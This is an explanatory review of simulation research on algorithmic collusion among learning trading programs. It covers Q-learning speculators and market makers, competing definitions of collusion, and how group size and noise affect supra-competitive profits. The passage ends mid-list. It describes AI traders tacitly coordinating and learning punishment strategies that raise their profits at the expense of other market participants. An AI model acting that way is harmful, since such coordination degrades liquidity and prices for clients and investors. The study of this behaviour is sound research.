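# Robustness of simulated collusion among AI traders to competition, differences between traders, and noise

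## What did the simulations find, and what would make the finding robust?

Economists use the term "algorithmic collusion" when pricing or trading programs with separate owners settle on behaviour that earns all of them more than competition should allow. Nobody instructs the programs to cooperate, and they exchange no messages. Much of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers place two or more learning programs in an artificial market, let them interact thousands or millions of times, and compare the result with what economic theory predicts for rational competitors. The best-known early experiments simulated firms setting prices for consumer goods. Later ones simulated financial markets, where the programs buy and sell a security or quote prices at which others can trade it.

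Theory supplies two reference points. In the Nash benchmark each trader maximises its own current profit given what the others do, so that no trader could earn more by changing its behaviour alone. In the cartel benchmark the traders act as one and maximise their joint profit. Profit above the Nash benchmark is supra-competitive profit. Because the gap between the benchmarks differs from market to market, researchers often place the programs' average profit π on a scale between them, the normalised profit gain:

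Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π_N is a trader's profit in the Nash benchmark and π_M its profit in the cartel (M for monopoly). A Δ of 0 means ordinary competition, a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel, and a negative Δ would mean the programs earn less than rational competitors would. Δ measures how high profits are but doesn't show why.

The reference experiment comes from product pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices against each other, each using a learning program with no prior knowledge of the market. Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both programs gradually returned to the high price.

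That reaction mattered more to Calvano and colleagues than the high price itself. They define collusion as requiring a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it unprofitable to deviate. High prices without such a scheme may only show that the programs failed to find their best strategy. They pointed to an experiment that the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak published in 2008, in which learning programs chose how much to produce and held back output, which raised prices. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits held back even more. Those programs had no means of punishing anyone, so something other than a threat must have kept their prices up.

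Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, use a wider definition. They call an outcome collusive if the traders earn supra-competitive profits and each could make a short-term gain by deviating, at the others' expense, whether or not punishment would follow. The finance writer Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" altogether. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he counted 322 variants of the word in a paper whose abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent, and asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. The term "supra-competitive profit" avoids this dispute because it doesn't imply a cause.

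### How Q-learning works

The main experiments in this debate all use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from 1989. Calvano and colleagues chose it because computer scientists use it widely, a few parameters describe it completely, and it shares its architecture with the more complex programs that mastered Go and chess.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, such as an order size or a price. The state is the information the program can use when it chooses an action. Each cell holds a Q-value, which is a running estimate of how much profit, now and later, that action brings in that state. If the state includes the last market price, the program can learn to act differently after a jump than after a calm price. If there is no state, the table has a single row, and the program can react to past events only through slow changes in its estimates.

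Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. The program finds the row for the current state, s.
2. It picks an action, a. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest Q-value in the row, which is exploitation. With probability ε it takes any action at random, which is exploration.
3. The market responds, and the program receives a profit π and arrives in a new state, s′.
4. The program updates the cell for the state and action it has just used.

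The update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new experience:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + ρ · highest Q-value in row s′]

The bracket contains the profit just earned plus the best value the program currently expects from the state it has reached, discounted by ρ because that value lies in the future. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. With α = 0.01, a new result of 4 changes a cell's value from 10 to 9.94. After a hundred more updates to that cell, the original estimate still has a weight of about 37%. A small α averages over many results, which reduces the effect of luck but slows learning. A large α gives more weight to recent results and less to older ones, which is why Dou and colleagues call α the forgetting rate.

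Only one cell changes at a time, so an action the program has stopped choosing keeps its last estimate, right or wrong, until the program happens to try it again while exploring. Much of the later argument about why these programs earn so much depends on this.

Exploration costs money because it means taking actions that look inferior, and it becomes less useful as the program's estimates improve. Designers therefore reduce it over time, usually by setting the probability of a random choice to ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds so far and β determines how fast exploration declines. With β = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a program still chooses at random 61% of the time after a million rounds and about 0.7% of the time after ten million. With β = 8 × 10⁻⁵, random choices are very rare after a hundred thousand rounds.

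Q-learning is proven to find the best policy for a single program in an unchanging environment under certain conditions, including that the program keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover two programs that learn side by side, because each is part of the other's environment, and when one revises its table, the other's past experience goes out of date. Calvano and colleagues note that such a pair is not guaranteed in advance to settle down, or to reach a Nash equilibrium if it does. Researchers therefore rely on simulation, which makes it very important to know whether a result from one set-up carries over to others.

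### The speculator study

In financial markets, unlike in shops, some participants know more than others. Two models from 1985 are still central to the subject, and each is the basis for one of the main studies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarises Albert Kyle's model, in which an informed trader hides orders among those of noise traders, whose orders have nothing to do with the asset's value, and a market maker sets the price from the total. Even a lone informed trader faces a trade-off, because a larger order earns more at a given price but also moves the price towards the true value, which reduces the trader's advantage.

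Dou and colleagues put several informed speculators in this market and let them trade repeatedly. Each period has a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value v comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Each speculator learns v exactly and submits an order x. A noise trader adds a random order with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The market maker sees only the sum of all these orders, y, and sets a price p. The asset then pays v, and each speculator earns (v − p) · x.

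Another group of investors ignores new information and compares the price only with the asset's long-run average value, v̄. They demand −ξ(p − v̄) units, so they buy when the price is below v̄ and sell when it is above, more strongly the larger ξ is. Dou and colleagues have in mind retail traders who follow price charts, or pension funds that hold contracts to expiry as a hedge. These investors affect how the market maker sets the price, because it minimises a weighted sum of the squared inventory it must hold and the squared pricing error. When ξ is large, the inventory motive dominates, and the price mostly reflects the quantity of orders. When ξ is small, the price is close to the market maker's best guess of v, as in Kyle's original model. The market maker in the simulation also learns, though by a simpler method. It fits straight lines to the last 10,000 periods of data to estimate the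 investors' demand and the relation between order flow and value.

The competitive and cartel benchmarks follow from a short calculation. Suppose each unit of total orders moves the price by λ, so that on average p = v̄ + λ(x₁ + x₂), with orders measured in units of (v − v̄)/λ. Two competing speculators each trade 1/3, which leaves a margin of 1/3 per unit and a profit of 1/9 each. In a cartel, each trades 1/4, which leaves a margin of 1/2 and a profit of 1/8 each. Cartel members therefore trade a quarter less on the same information and earn 12.5% more. But each can gain by cheating, because the best reply to a partner who trades 1/4 is to trade 3/8, which raises the cheater's profit from 0.125 to about 0.141 and cuts the partner's to about 0.094.

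In the baseline simulation, two Q-learning programs played the speculators. Each chose among 15 order sizes, on a grid that ran from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the Nash order. The state combined the last price (31 levels), the last asset value (10 levels) and the current asset value (10 levels), so each program had a table of 3,100 rows and 46,500 cells to fill. Dou and colleagues set α = 0.01, β = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and ρ = 0.95. The exploration clock ran separately for each asset value, and random exploration alone tried each order size about 1.3 million times. They fixed ξ at 500, which gave investors who ignore information a strong presence, and tested low noise (σ_u = 0.1) and high noise (σ_u = 100). Each experiment consisted of 1,000 independent sessions. A session counted as finished only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million consecutive periods, which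 took at least about 20 million periods in total.

With low noise, Δ averaged about 0.75, and the speculators' profits were about 10% above the Nash benchmark. These figures reflect the same result, because a full cartel would earn only 12.5% more than two competitors, and three quarters of that is a little over 9%. Δ alone may suggest a far larger transfer of money than the simulation produced, but the 10% figure understates how close the programs came to a full cartel's profits.

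"Low noise" in this baseline also means very little noise compared with the speculators' trades. With ξ = 500 the price impact λ is about 0.002, so a speculator who sees a value one standard deviation above average trades between 125 and 167 units, while the noise trader's typical order is a tenth of a unit. The speculators' total trade can therefore be inferred almost exactly from the last price. Dou and colleagues found supra-competitive profits with high noise as well. They attribute the profits to price-trigger strategies, a form of punishment, when noise is low, and to over-pruning, a learning error, when it is high.

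Other participants bear the cost of collusion. In the simulations, a higher Δ was associated with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. The study is a July 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which Dou and colleagues were then revising for the *American Economic Review*.

### The market-maker study

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) puts the learning programs on the other side of the trade, as market makers, or dealers. They have no information about the asset's value and quote prices to clients who may know more. The paper builds on a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985, in which a dealer loses money to well-informed clients and must charge everyone a little extra to make up for it. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

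In the simulated game, a client wants to buy one share that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The client values the share at its true worth plus a private amount, which could reflect an urgent need for the share. This amount is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Two dealers quote prices at the same time, and the client buys at the lower price unless it exceeds the client's valuation. If the dealers quote the same price, they split the sale. Then the next client arrives, with a new share and a new valuation.

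The share is worth 2 on average, but a client is more likely to buy when it is worth 4, so a dealer who charged 2 would lose money. The competitive price, at which a dealer just breaks even, is 2.68. At any higher price, a dealer could take the whole sale by slightly undercutting the other, so in theory two dealers are enough to drive the price down to that level. Quotes in the simulation move in steps of 0.1, which allows a Nash equilibrium at 2.8 but none above it.

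Each dealer's program chose among 139 prices, from 1.1 to 14.9. It had no state. Its table was a single list of 139 estimates, and the update kept only the profit just earned:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) · old Q(a) + α · π

Colliard and colleagues set α = 0.01 and β = 8 × 10⁻⁵, and started every estimate at a random value between 3 and 6. No price in this market brings an average profit close to that, so every price looked attractive until the program had tried it. There were 1,000 runs, each with 1 million clients arriving one at a time. A program explored about 12,500 times in a run, or roughly 90 times per price. This was a small fraction of the exploration in the speculator study.

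Quotes fell over roughly the first 20,000 clients and then stopped falling. At the end of the run, the average price was 4.97 and the most common was 4.60. The dealers finished on the same price in all 1,000 runs, and that price never fell to the competitive level. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that quotes were sometimes almost twice the competitive price. The gap is wider when measured by the premium clients paid over the share's average worth of 2, which averaged 2.97 and would have been 0.68 under competition.

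At a price of 5, each dealer earned an average of 0.30 per client. Either could have earned 0.59 by quoting 4.90 and taking the other's business. The programs never learned this, which Colliard and colleagues attribute to noisy feedback and exploration that declined over time.

Punishment cannot explain the result, because a dealer would have to notice an undercutter's low price and respond to it, and these programs cannot condition a quote on any past price or trade. Colliard and colleagues stress that this lack of memory is decisive. Programs that took future profits into account would also be unable to punish undercutting if they had no memory of past prices or trades.

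Colliard and colleagues report prices and spreads, but a rough Δ can be calculated from their settings. The two dealers' joint profit would peak at about 0.70 per client, at a price of about 6.5. At a price of 5 they earn about 0.61. Measured from the Nash price of 2.8, that gives a Δ of about 0.86. This does not show that dealers collude more than the speculators, whose Δ is 0.75, because competition leaves different amounts of profit in the two games. Competing dealers would earn almost nothing, so nearly all of their profit at a price of 5 is supra-competitive, whereas competing speculators already earn eight ninths of what a cartel would.

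The comparison shows how the definitions differ. The dealers' outcome meets Dou and colleagues' test for collusion, because profits are supra-competitive and either dealer could gain by deviating at the other's expense. It fails Calvano and colleagues' test, because deviations go unpunished and each program clearly forgoes profit it could earn. Colliard and colleagues say that tacit collusion does not explain the high prices. They posted a first version of the study in 2022, and *The Review of Financial Studies* published it in 2026; the figures here come from the March 2025 working version.

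### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers describe such findings as robust or fragile, but they use "robust" for at least three different claims.

A result is *robust to parameters* if supra-competitive profits return when the researcher changes a number and lets the same kind of program learn again from the beginning. The number may describe the market, such as the amount of noise, or the learner, such as α. Calvano and colleagues use "robust" in this sense when they say their product-pricing result is robust to differences in cost or demand, the number of firms and several forms of uncertainty. Dou and colleagues do too when they write that their results hold for other values of α and β, provided these stay in a range that ensures good learning. This condition is reasonable, but it leaves open what happens when programs learn badly, as a critic may suspect real ones do.

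A finding is *robust to the algorithm* if it holds when the learning rule itself changes. Varying α and β cannot test this, because the traders still use Q-learning. Q-learning leaves untried cells unchanged, and a result that depends on this might vanish under a method that updates them. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), a theoretical paper on product pricing, examines whether other learning agents also collude.

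A robust finding would also hold when a program meets a partner it did not train with. In both central studies the programs learned together in the same run, which is called self-play training, so each table is a response to one particular partner. Suppose a dealer from a run that ended at 4.60 met a dealer from a run that ended at 5.50. Every client who bought would buy from the cheaper dealer, and the other would earn nothing until its estimates had fallen far enough for it to try another price. The original runs don't show what the pair would do after that. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), also on product pricing, studies the stage after training and treats it as a meta-game, in which the players choose among whole strategies instead of single prices.

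A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, programs might reach high profits at every noise level and learning rate tested, but lose them as soon as one firm replaces its software. Regulators arguably need the partner test most, because competing firms do not normally train their programs together from scratch. Parameter tests are by far the easiest to run, and most of the checks in the original studies are of this type.

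Robustness can refer to the high profits or to their cause. If Δ stays high after a change in the setting, the profits have persisted, but their cause may have changed from punishment to learning error, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) makes this distinction for competing programs that each sell off a large holding. To identify the cause, researchers usually run a deviation-response experiment, in which they briefly force one trained program off its usual course and record how the others react. Without such a test, a high Δ in a new setting shows only that the traders earned more than the Nash benchmark.

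Some disputes concern parameters such as the number of traders, the amount of noise, and how well and how long the programs learn. Others concern differences between traders, who may have different information, learning rates or learning methods. Simulations can test whether collusion depends on the partner by adding new entrants or opponent-aware rivals, which predict how others will act or learn and take advantage of it. Mixing learning methods, or using deep-learning or language-model traders, tests whether the result depends on the algorithm. Adding realistic order flow, or dealers who carry inventory from one trade to the next, is a larger change than varying a parameter because it replaces the market model itself. Simulations can only partly answer whether trading firms would deploy such learners at all, since that depends on costs and incentives.

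## Do the excess profits survive more competing traders?

Both central studies begin with two traders. Economists generally expect coordination to be harder in larger groups, because each member gets a smaller share of the joint profit and has more to gain by defecting.

More traders can also change the competitive benchmark. Speculators compete on quantity, and each trades a little less to protect the price. This restraint weakens as their number grows, so ordinary competition becomes tougher with every new speculator. A fall in speculators' profits after entry may therefore occur without any change in collusion. The benchmark stays the same for dealers, who compete on price, because in theory two dealers are enough for full competition.

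### Two to nine speculators

Dou and colleagues repeated their baseline experiment with two to nine speculators. With high noise, Δ fell over the whole range as the number of speculators rose. With low noise, it fell only from four speculators upwards. At both noise levels, liquidity and price informativeness rose relative to the cartel benchmark, and pricing errors shrank.

The low-noise result agrees with Dou and colleagues' theory for rational traders, which predicts that price-trigger collusion weakens with each extra member once the group is large enough. They explained the high-noise result in the July 2024 version of the paper. Learning bias makes the programs undervalue large orders, but through exploration they learn how much a large order can earn. Adding speculators increases the gain from a large order without changing the bias, so the programs are more likely to discover the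 competitive strategy.

The 2024 version also reports that, with low noise, average profit fell from 97% to 87% of what a cartel member would earn as the number of speculators rose from two to six. Dou and colleagues interpret this as a decline in collusion, but whether this is right depends on how far the competitive benchmark fell at the same time.

### What Δ means in a larger group

The earlier calculation for two speculators extends to any number I, provided each unit of total orders still moves the price by a fixed amount λ. In the Nash benchmark, each speculator trades (v − v̄)/[(I + 1)λ]. Together they close all but 1/(I + 1) of the gap between the average value v̄ and the true value v, and each earns:

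Nash profit = (v − v̄)² / [(I + 1)²λ]

A cartel closes only half the gap, and its members share the order equally:

Cartel profit = (v − v̄)² / (4Iλ)

The price impact and the asset's value cancel out of the ratio between them:

Cartel profit / Nash profit = (I + 1)² / (4I)

The order sizes come from Dou and colleagues. The figures in the table are calculated from those sizes and are not simulation results. Treating λ as fixed is a close approximation in the baseline, where the investors who ignore information keep it near 1/500 however many speculators trade.

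| Speculators | Cartel profit ÷ Nash profit | Gain over Nash at Δ = 0.75 | Δ needed for a 9.4% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 9.4% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 42% | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 78% | 0.09 |
| 9 | 2.78 | 133% | 0.05 |

With more speculators, a lower Δ can go with a much larger percentage gain in profit. A perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more than its Nash benchmark, while a perfect cartel of nine earns 178% more. If Δ fell to 0.25 with nine speculators, they would still earn 44% more than the benchmark.

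The same arithmetic changes how the 2024 figures should be read. Relative to a cartel member's profit of 1, the reported profits are 0.97 with two speculators and 0.87 with six, and the Nash profits are 0.89 and 0.49. Δ is therefore about 0.73 and 0.75, which are too close to distinguish given the rounding, but the gain over the Nash profit rises from about 9% to about 78%. The later finding that Δ falls as the number of speculators increases from four is compatible with these figures if Δ first rises somewhat between two and four.

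The effect on everyone else in the market depends on the speculators' joint profit. A cartel's joint profit is the same whatever its size, so the 2024 figures imply that six learning programs together earned about 10% less than two did. In theory, six ordinary competitors would together have earned 45% less than two. Adding programs therefore helped the other participants, but far less than adding ordinary competitors would have.

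Δ can also be high when orders are far from the cartel size. Joint profit changes little near its peak, so speculators whose orders lie halfway between the Nash and cartel sizes already reach a Δ of 0.75, however many speculators there are. Programs that picked at random from the 15 available order sizes would average about 0.68 with two speculators and 0.73 with six. A high Δ in a larger group is therefore weak evidence of coordination by itself. The evidence is stronger for two speculators, because Δ dropped to zero in the low-noise market when Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' state, which left the programs unable to detect a deviation.

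The ratio (I + 1)²/(4I) also measures the temptation to cheat. A speculator who makes the best possible deviation from a full cartel multiplies its own profit by this amount for one period, or by 1.125 in a group of two and 2.78 in a group of nine. Suppose the others respond with two periods of Nash trading, about as long as the punishment Dou and colleagues observed, and the speculator values the next period's profit at 95% of today's, as in their baseline. Cheating on a full cartel then pays only in a group of six or more. Q-learning programs don't reason this way, and partial restraint could survive in larger groups, but the calculation suggests why a short punishment that works for two speculators may fail for nine.

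### Three to ten dealers

Colliard and colleagues ran their market-making game with three to ten dealers and compared the results with the two-dealer baseline. As the number of dealers rose, their quotes and average profit per share sold moved gradually closer to competitive levels. Standard theory does not predict this gradual change.

This happens because the gain a dealer can discover by undercutting grows with the number of rivals. Dealers who quote the same price split the sale, so each one's profit shrinks as the group grows, but a dealer who undercuts the rest takes the whole sale however many rivals there are. With two dealers tied at a price of 5, a cut to 4.90 gains the undercutter 0.29 per client. With five, each dealer would earn only 0.12 from the tie, so the same cut would gain 0.47. With ten, it would gain 0.53.

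Profits at the shared price also fluctuate less when more dealers split them, so a program can compare the two prices more easily. Colliard and colleagues describe the combined effect as a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the average gain from undercutting, and the noise comes from clients who decline to buy and from shares that turn out to be worth 4.

Their settings allow a rough estimate of this effect. The profit from quoting 4.90 has a standard deviation of about 1.3, more than twice its average. A dealer with one rival would need to try each price a little over 100 times for the expected gain from undercutting to reach twice its standard error. With four rivals, the dealer would need about 33 trials of each price, and with nine, about 25. The baseline gives roughly 90 random trials per price, so the advantage of undercutting was hard to detect with two dealers and much easier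 to detect with five.

Learning in the simulation is harder than this, because the programs give old results less and less weight and their rivals keep changing prices. The gain from undercutting also shrinks as prices fall, so at some point even programs in a large group have trouble detecting it. These effects fit the simulations' gradual decline in excess profits better than they would fit a sudden switch to competition at a particular number of traders.

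Colliard and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Canadian stocks in which Brogaard and Garriott found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed gradually as new high-frequency market makers entered. This matches the simulation, but it does not establish that the firms used learning programs or had failed to learn to undercut. The gap could also narrow gradually if dealers had different costs or could hold only a limited amount of stock.

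### Is there a number at which the excess disappears?

A 2022 study by Álvaro Cartea and co-authors found a much sharper effect, according to Pastushkov's *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024). Cartea and co-authors also simulated dealers who quote prices to clients. Their programs were multi-armed bandits, which learn the average reward of each action without keeping track of any state. Pastushkov reports that prices converged to the competitive level with five or more dealers. Elsewhere he puts the number at five to seven for programs that use the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule.

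Smaller groups did not always keep prices high either. The excess seemed to arise only when dealers used the same algorithm and began learning at the same time, and it took a very long time to develop. Cartea and co-authors concluded that this outcome was extremely unlikely in financial markets and gave regulators no cause for concern.

The learning rule may partly explain the difference from Colliard and colleagues' gradual decline. A UCB program adds a bonus to each action's average reward, and the bonus is larger for actions it has seldom tried, so the program tends to retry a price that did badly at first by chance. In Colliard and colleagues' version of Q-learning, random exploration fades on a fixed schedule, whether or not the program has learned what undercutting would earn. A threshold of five dealers found with UCB may therefore not hold for Q-learning.

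In Bingyan Han's *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022), dealers using Q-learning learned to cooperate without communicating. Pastushkov reports that adding more dealers did not necessarily remove the excess profits. But Han gave the dealers "stag hunt" payoffs, which means that they all do best if everyone cooperates, and no one gains by cheating alone. Cooperation of this kind needs no punishment to sustain it. Adding dealers makes it harder to get everyone to cooperate in the first place, but it does not create the incentive to cheat that undermines a cartel.

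A 2021 study of product pricing by Matthias Hettich supports the view that large groups compete. According to Pastushkov's summary, it found that firms using deep-learning programs stopped colluding in large oligopolies of up to ten firms. These firms sold goods and faced neither better-informed customers nor noise traders, so the number of firms at which collusion stopped may not apply to securities.

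### A hundred traders in a central market

Most simulations of algorithmic collusion in financial markets use fewer than ten traders. Pastushkov used 100, and also replaced the specialised dealers with a central market in which every trader can supply liquidity. The traders buy a risky asset from a seller who offers 1,000 shares at any price, so if they all bid less, they get the same shares for less. Collusion therefore pushes the price down here, whereas colluding dealers who sell to clients push it up.

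In each period, a trader chooses whether to pay a fee to learn exactly what the asset will pay next period or to rely on the asset's average past growth. It also chooses whether to commit 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of its wealth, which makes ten possible strategies. A central auction then sets a single price at which demand equals the 1,000 shares. No trader bids above its own estimate of the asset's value, so the price cannot exceed the highest estimate.

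The traders do not know how many rivals they have or what those rivals are doing. Each uses the UCB rule to learn which strategy has brought the best returns. Pastushkov tested information fees from 0 to 10, with 50 simulations of 2,500 periods at each fee. The asset's payoff started at 30, and the traders' initial wealth was random, averaging 500.

Pastushkov used an index to measure how competitive the price was. It is 1 if the price equals what it would have been had everyone committed all their wealth, and 0 if it equals what it would have been had everyone committed 1%. He calls the index Δ, the same symbol used for the normalised profit gain, but it measures prices instead of profits, and a higher value indicates more competition instead of less.

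With a hundred traders, some non-competitive pricing remained. The average index was below 1 at every fee, as was the range covering the middle 80% of simulations. The index was further below 1 when information was cheap, but Pastushkov describes the overall effect as "rather small".

Even this small shortfall need not come from coordination. At the starting values, the traders together have about 50,000 units of wealth, and buying all the shares at 30 each takes 30,000. If traders chose at random among the five fractions of their wealth they can commit, they would commit about half of it, or 25,000, and the price would be about 25. Since UCB programs keep trying other strategies, some of the shortfall could come from experimentation. The upper end of the index is also not a Nash benchmark, because Pastushkov could not calculate a single best strategy for this market.

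Pastushkov tested separately for what Cartea and co-authors call pseudo-collusion, in which traders settle on strategies that benefit the group but are not individually best, without punishing those who deviate. He ran the simulation for 10,000 periods and examined the last 2,000. He selected the traders who used one strategy at least 80% of the time and calculated, for each period, whether another strategy would have earned them more. A trader passed if its choice had been the best in at least half of the periods.

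When information was free, about 56 of the 100 traders had settled on one strategy, and 76% of those passed. At fees between 0.02 and 0.08, about half had settled, and only 30% to 36% of those passed. At fees of 2 or more, between 68 and 82 traders had settled, and 57% to 63% of those passed. Pastushkov concludes that pseudo-collusion is most likely when information is cheap but not free, which is also when prices were less competitive.

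The test covers only half of the definition, because it identifies traders who could have earned more but not whether their mistakes helped the others. A trader who bid too much, or who bought information that wasn't worth the fee, would also fail the test, just like one who held back. The drop from 76% to 30% also came with a fee of only 0.02, compared with an average starting wealth of 500. That suggests the test partly reflects how hard it is to choose between two nearly equal strategies.

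When information was expensive, prices were closer to the asset's true value if traders could hold back some of their wealth than in a comparison market where they had to commit all of it. Informed traders kept a larger share of total wealth when they could limit their bids, and their trading moved the price towards the true value. This improved accuracy more than the small loss of competition reduced it.

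Pastushkov attributes the conflict between his findings and those of Cartea and co-authors to market structure. In their market, specialised dealers set the prices and a client can refuse every quote, whereas in his, any trader can provide liquidity and the seller accepts any price. He adds that his findings hold only for the market he modelled. Because the market, the measure and the number of traders all changed together, his study cannot show what a hundred traders would do in either of the central experiments.

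### Which real markets have so few competitors?

The small-number results matter most where only a few firms compete for the same trade, which can happen even in a market with many firms. When a client asks for quotes in a dealer market, only the dealers contacted compete for the trade. A currency or bond market may have dozens of dealers, but a trade for which the client contacts only two is closer to the two-dealer simulation than to the ten-dealer one. Pastushkov considers Cartea and co-authors' model a good description of currency and interest-rate dealer markets, and his own closer to central exchanges for shares and their derivatives.

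On an exchange, any firm can post a price, which makes a small, closed group less likely in a heavily traded share. Competition may be much weaker in an individual option contract or a rarely traded stock, where few firms find it worthwhile to quote all day. The relevant number of competitors is the number of firms that regularly offer the best price in a given security.

For speculators, the number of competitors depends on how many firms have the same information. Dou and colleagues have in mind hedge funds and proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. All the speculators in their model share the same knowledge, so they correspond to real firms that have found the same short-lived signal. That group could be very small even in a market with thousands of participants. If many firms could extract the signal from public data, the group would be larger and would compete away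 more of the profit.

To apply the simulations to a real market, a regulator would need to count the competitors for each security, or for each request for a quote in dealer markets. Colliard and colleagues cite studies in which algorithms set the price in about 42% of stock trades and 60% of currency trades, but those figures don't measure how many independent firms compete for each trade. Until recently, most such algorithms also followed fixed rules.

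Such a count would also change over time, since high profits attract new firms. In the experiments with two to nine speculators and with two to ten dealers, all the programs started in the first round and learned together. A firm that enters after its rivals have finished learning faces a different situation, even if the final number of competitors is the same.

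## Does market noise prevent the coordination or produce it?

In the best-known product-pricing experiments, every firm sees what its rivals charged in the last round, but speculators see only the market price. Noise traders also move that price, so a jump may come from a rival's large order or from noise trading. This makes it harder to punish a rival who trades too much, and economists have long treated noise as an obstacle to collusion. But noise also distorts what a learning program finds out about its own orders, which can raise profits.

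### Punishment when no one can see who cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how a cartel could police itself under these conditions. Firms choose how much to produce and observe only the market price, which depends on total output and a random demand shock. They hold back output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then all produce the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods before holding back again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely, and restraint is stable when these two effects balance.

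No firm in the model ever cheats, and every firm knows that price wars start only because demand is sometimes low. The firms still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise nothing would deter overproduction. During a price war, each firm's best reply is to produce the competitive amount as long as the others do.

The value of belonging to such a cartel is:

V = π_N / (1 − ρ) + (π_C − π_N) / [1 − ρ + (ρ − ρ^T) · F]

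Here π_N is the competitive profit per period, π_C the profit during restraint, ρ the discount factor and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period. A price war lasts T − 1 periods. With ρ = 0.95 and no price wars, collusion is worth 20 times the extra profit from a single period of restraint. If chance starts a two-period price war in 10% of normal periods, the multiple falls to about 17, and with ten-period wars it falls to about 11. Noise therefore reduces the cartel's profit by starting price wars when nobody has cheated, in addition to making cheating harder to recognise.

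Green and Porter accepted that firms could in principle arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but they assumed an explicit agreement because the scheme is complex and requires close coordination.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007) proves a more severe result for two firms that choose quantities. Collusion is impossible if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, the firms can respond to it quickly, and the signals depend only on total supply. Reacting faster lets the firms punish cheating sooner, but it also gives them less evidence for each decision. Over a period of length D, the effect of extra output on the accumulated signal grows in proportion to D, while random movements grow only with √D, so cutting the period to a quarter halves the ratio of signal to noise. To deter cheating on such weak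 evidence, the firms would have to start price wars so often that they would lose everything they gained from collusion.

Firms could reduce false alarms by waiting and pooling evidence from several periods, but they can't commit to waiting. If prices looked low halfway through, each firm would want to cut output to avoid a price war. Each would also expect its rival to do some of the cutting, and so would overproduce from the start.

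Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the problem with a real cartel that produced lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried and failed to maintain a target price, which gave them only a noisy signal about total supply. Later their trade association collected output figures from each company every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little.

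Traders in electronic markets also react quickly and often see only totals. The speculator simulations do not test the effect of faster reactions. Dou and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.95 to represent high-frequency trading, and found that Δ rises with the discount factor when noise is low. But a higher discount factor only makes the programs value the future more. It does not change the noise in each price, so the experiment omits the loss of evidence that makes collusion impossible in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model.

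### Profits fall with noise, then rise

Dou and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise trader's orders, σ_u, from about 0.007 to about 150, with ξ fixed at 500. Δ was high when noise was very low, declined as noise increased, and rose again when noise became high. Its average stayed above zero throughout. If noise only hindered coordination, Δ should have fallen towards zero as noise increased.

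They then classified each session by how the trained programs reacted to a forced disturbance. Up to a σ_u of about 3, the programs mostly used price-trigger strategies, trading cautiously until the price moved too far and then punishing the move by trading aggressively for a while. The share of sessions with punishment fell as σ_u rose further, and from a σ_u of about 20, most sessions showed none.

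When the asset's value is one standard deviation above average, a speculator who switches from the cartel order to the Nash order adds 42 units to total orders. A program would have to detect this deviation, and punishment had largely disappeared by the time a typical noise order was about half as large.

This part of the result agrees with Dou and colleagues' theory for rational speculators, in which price-trigger collusion is possible only when noise is low and investors who ignore information have a strong presence. Without enough of these investors, the market maker focuses on estimating the asset's value. Speculators then have to trade very cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so the price shows little about their orders even when noise trading is low.

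To test the role of these investors, Dou and colleagues reduced ξ from 500 to 5. Punishment disappeared at both noise levels tested, 0.1 and 100. But their settings suggest a simpler explanation than the theory's. Even with ξ at 5, their pricing formula gives the market maker's estimate of value a weight of less than 1%. The main change is that price impact rises a hundredfold, so the speculators' orders shrink while the noise trader's stay the same size. A σ_u of 0.1 then disturbs the price as much as a σ_u of 10 did before, which is in the middle of the U-shaped curve. The experiment confirms that relative noise matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a market maker who concentrates on value.

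### How the programs learn to punish

A Q-learning program does not know that it has rivals, so it cannot decide to threaten them. Dou and colleagues explain the price-trigger strategy as a result of the order in which the programs' estimates change:

1. While exploration is frequent, the programs trade largely at random. Large orders earn more than small ones against such rivals, so every program comes to rate them highly.
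2. As exploration fades, all the programs place large orders at the same time. The price moves strongly towards the asset's value, profits shrink, and the ratings of large orders fall in every row of the table.
3. In rows where the last price moved only moderately, large orders eventually rate below small ones. The programs begin to trade cautiously in these rows, which keeps the next price moderate and brings them back to similar rows. Cautious trading by everyone is profitable, so the ratings of small orders climb.
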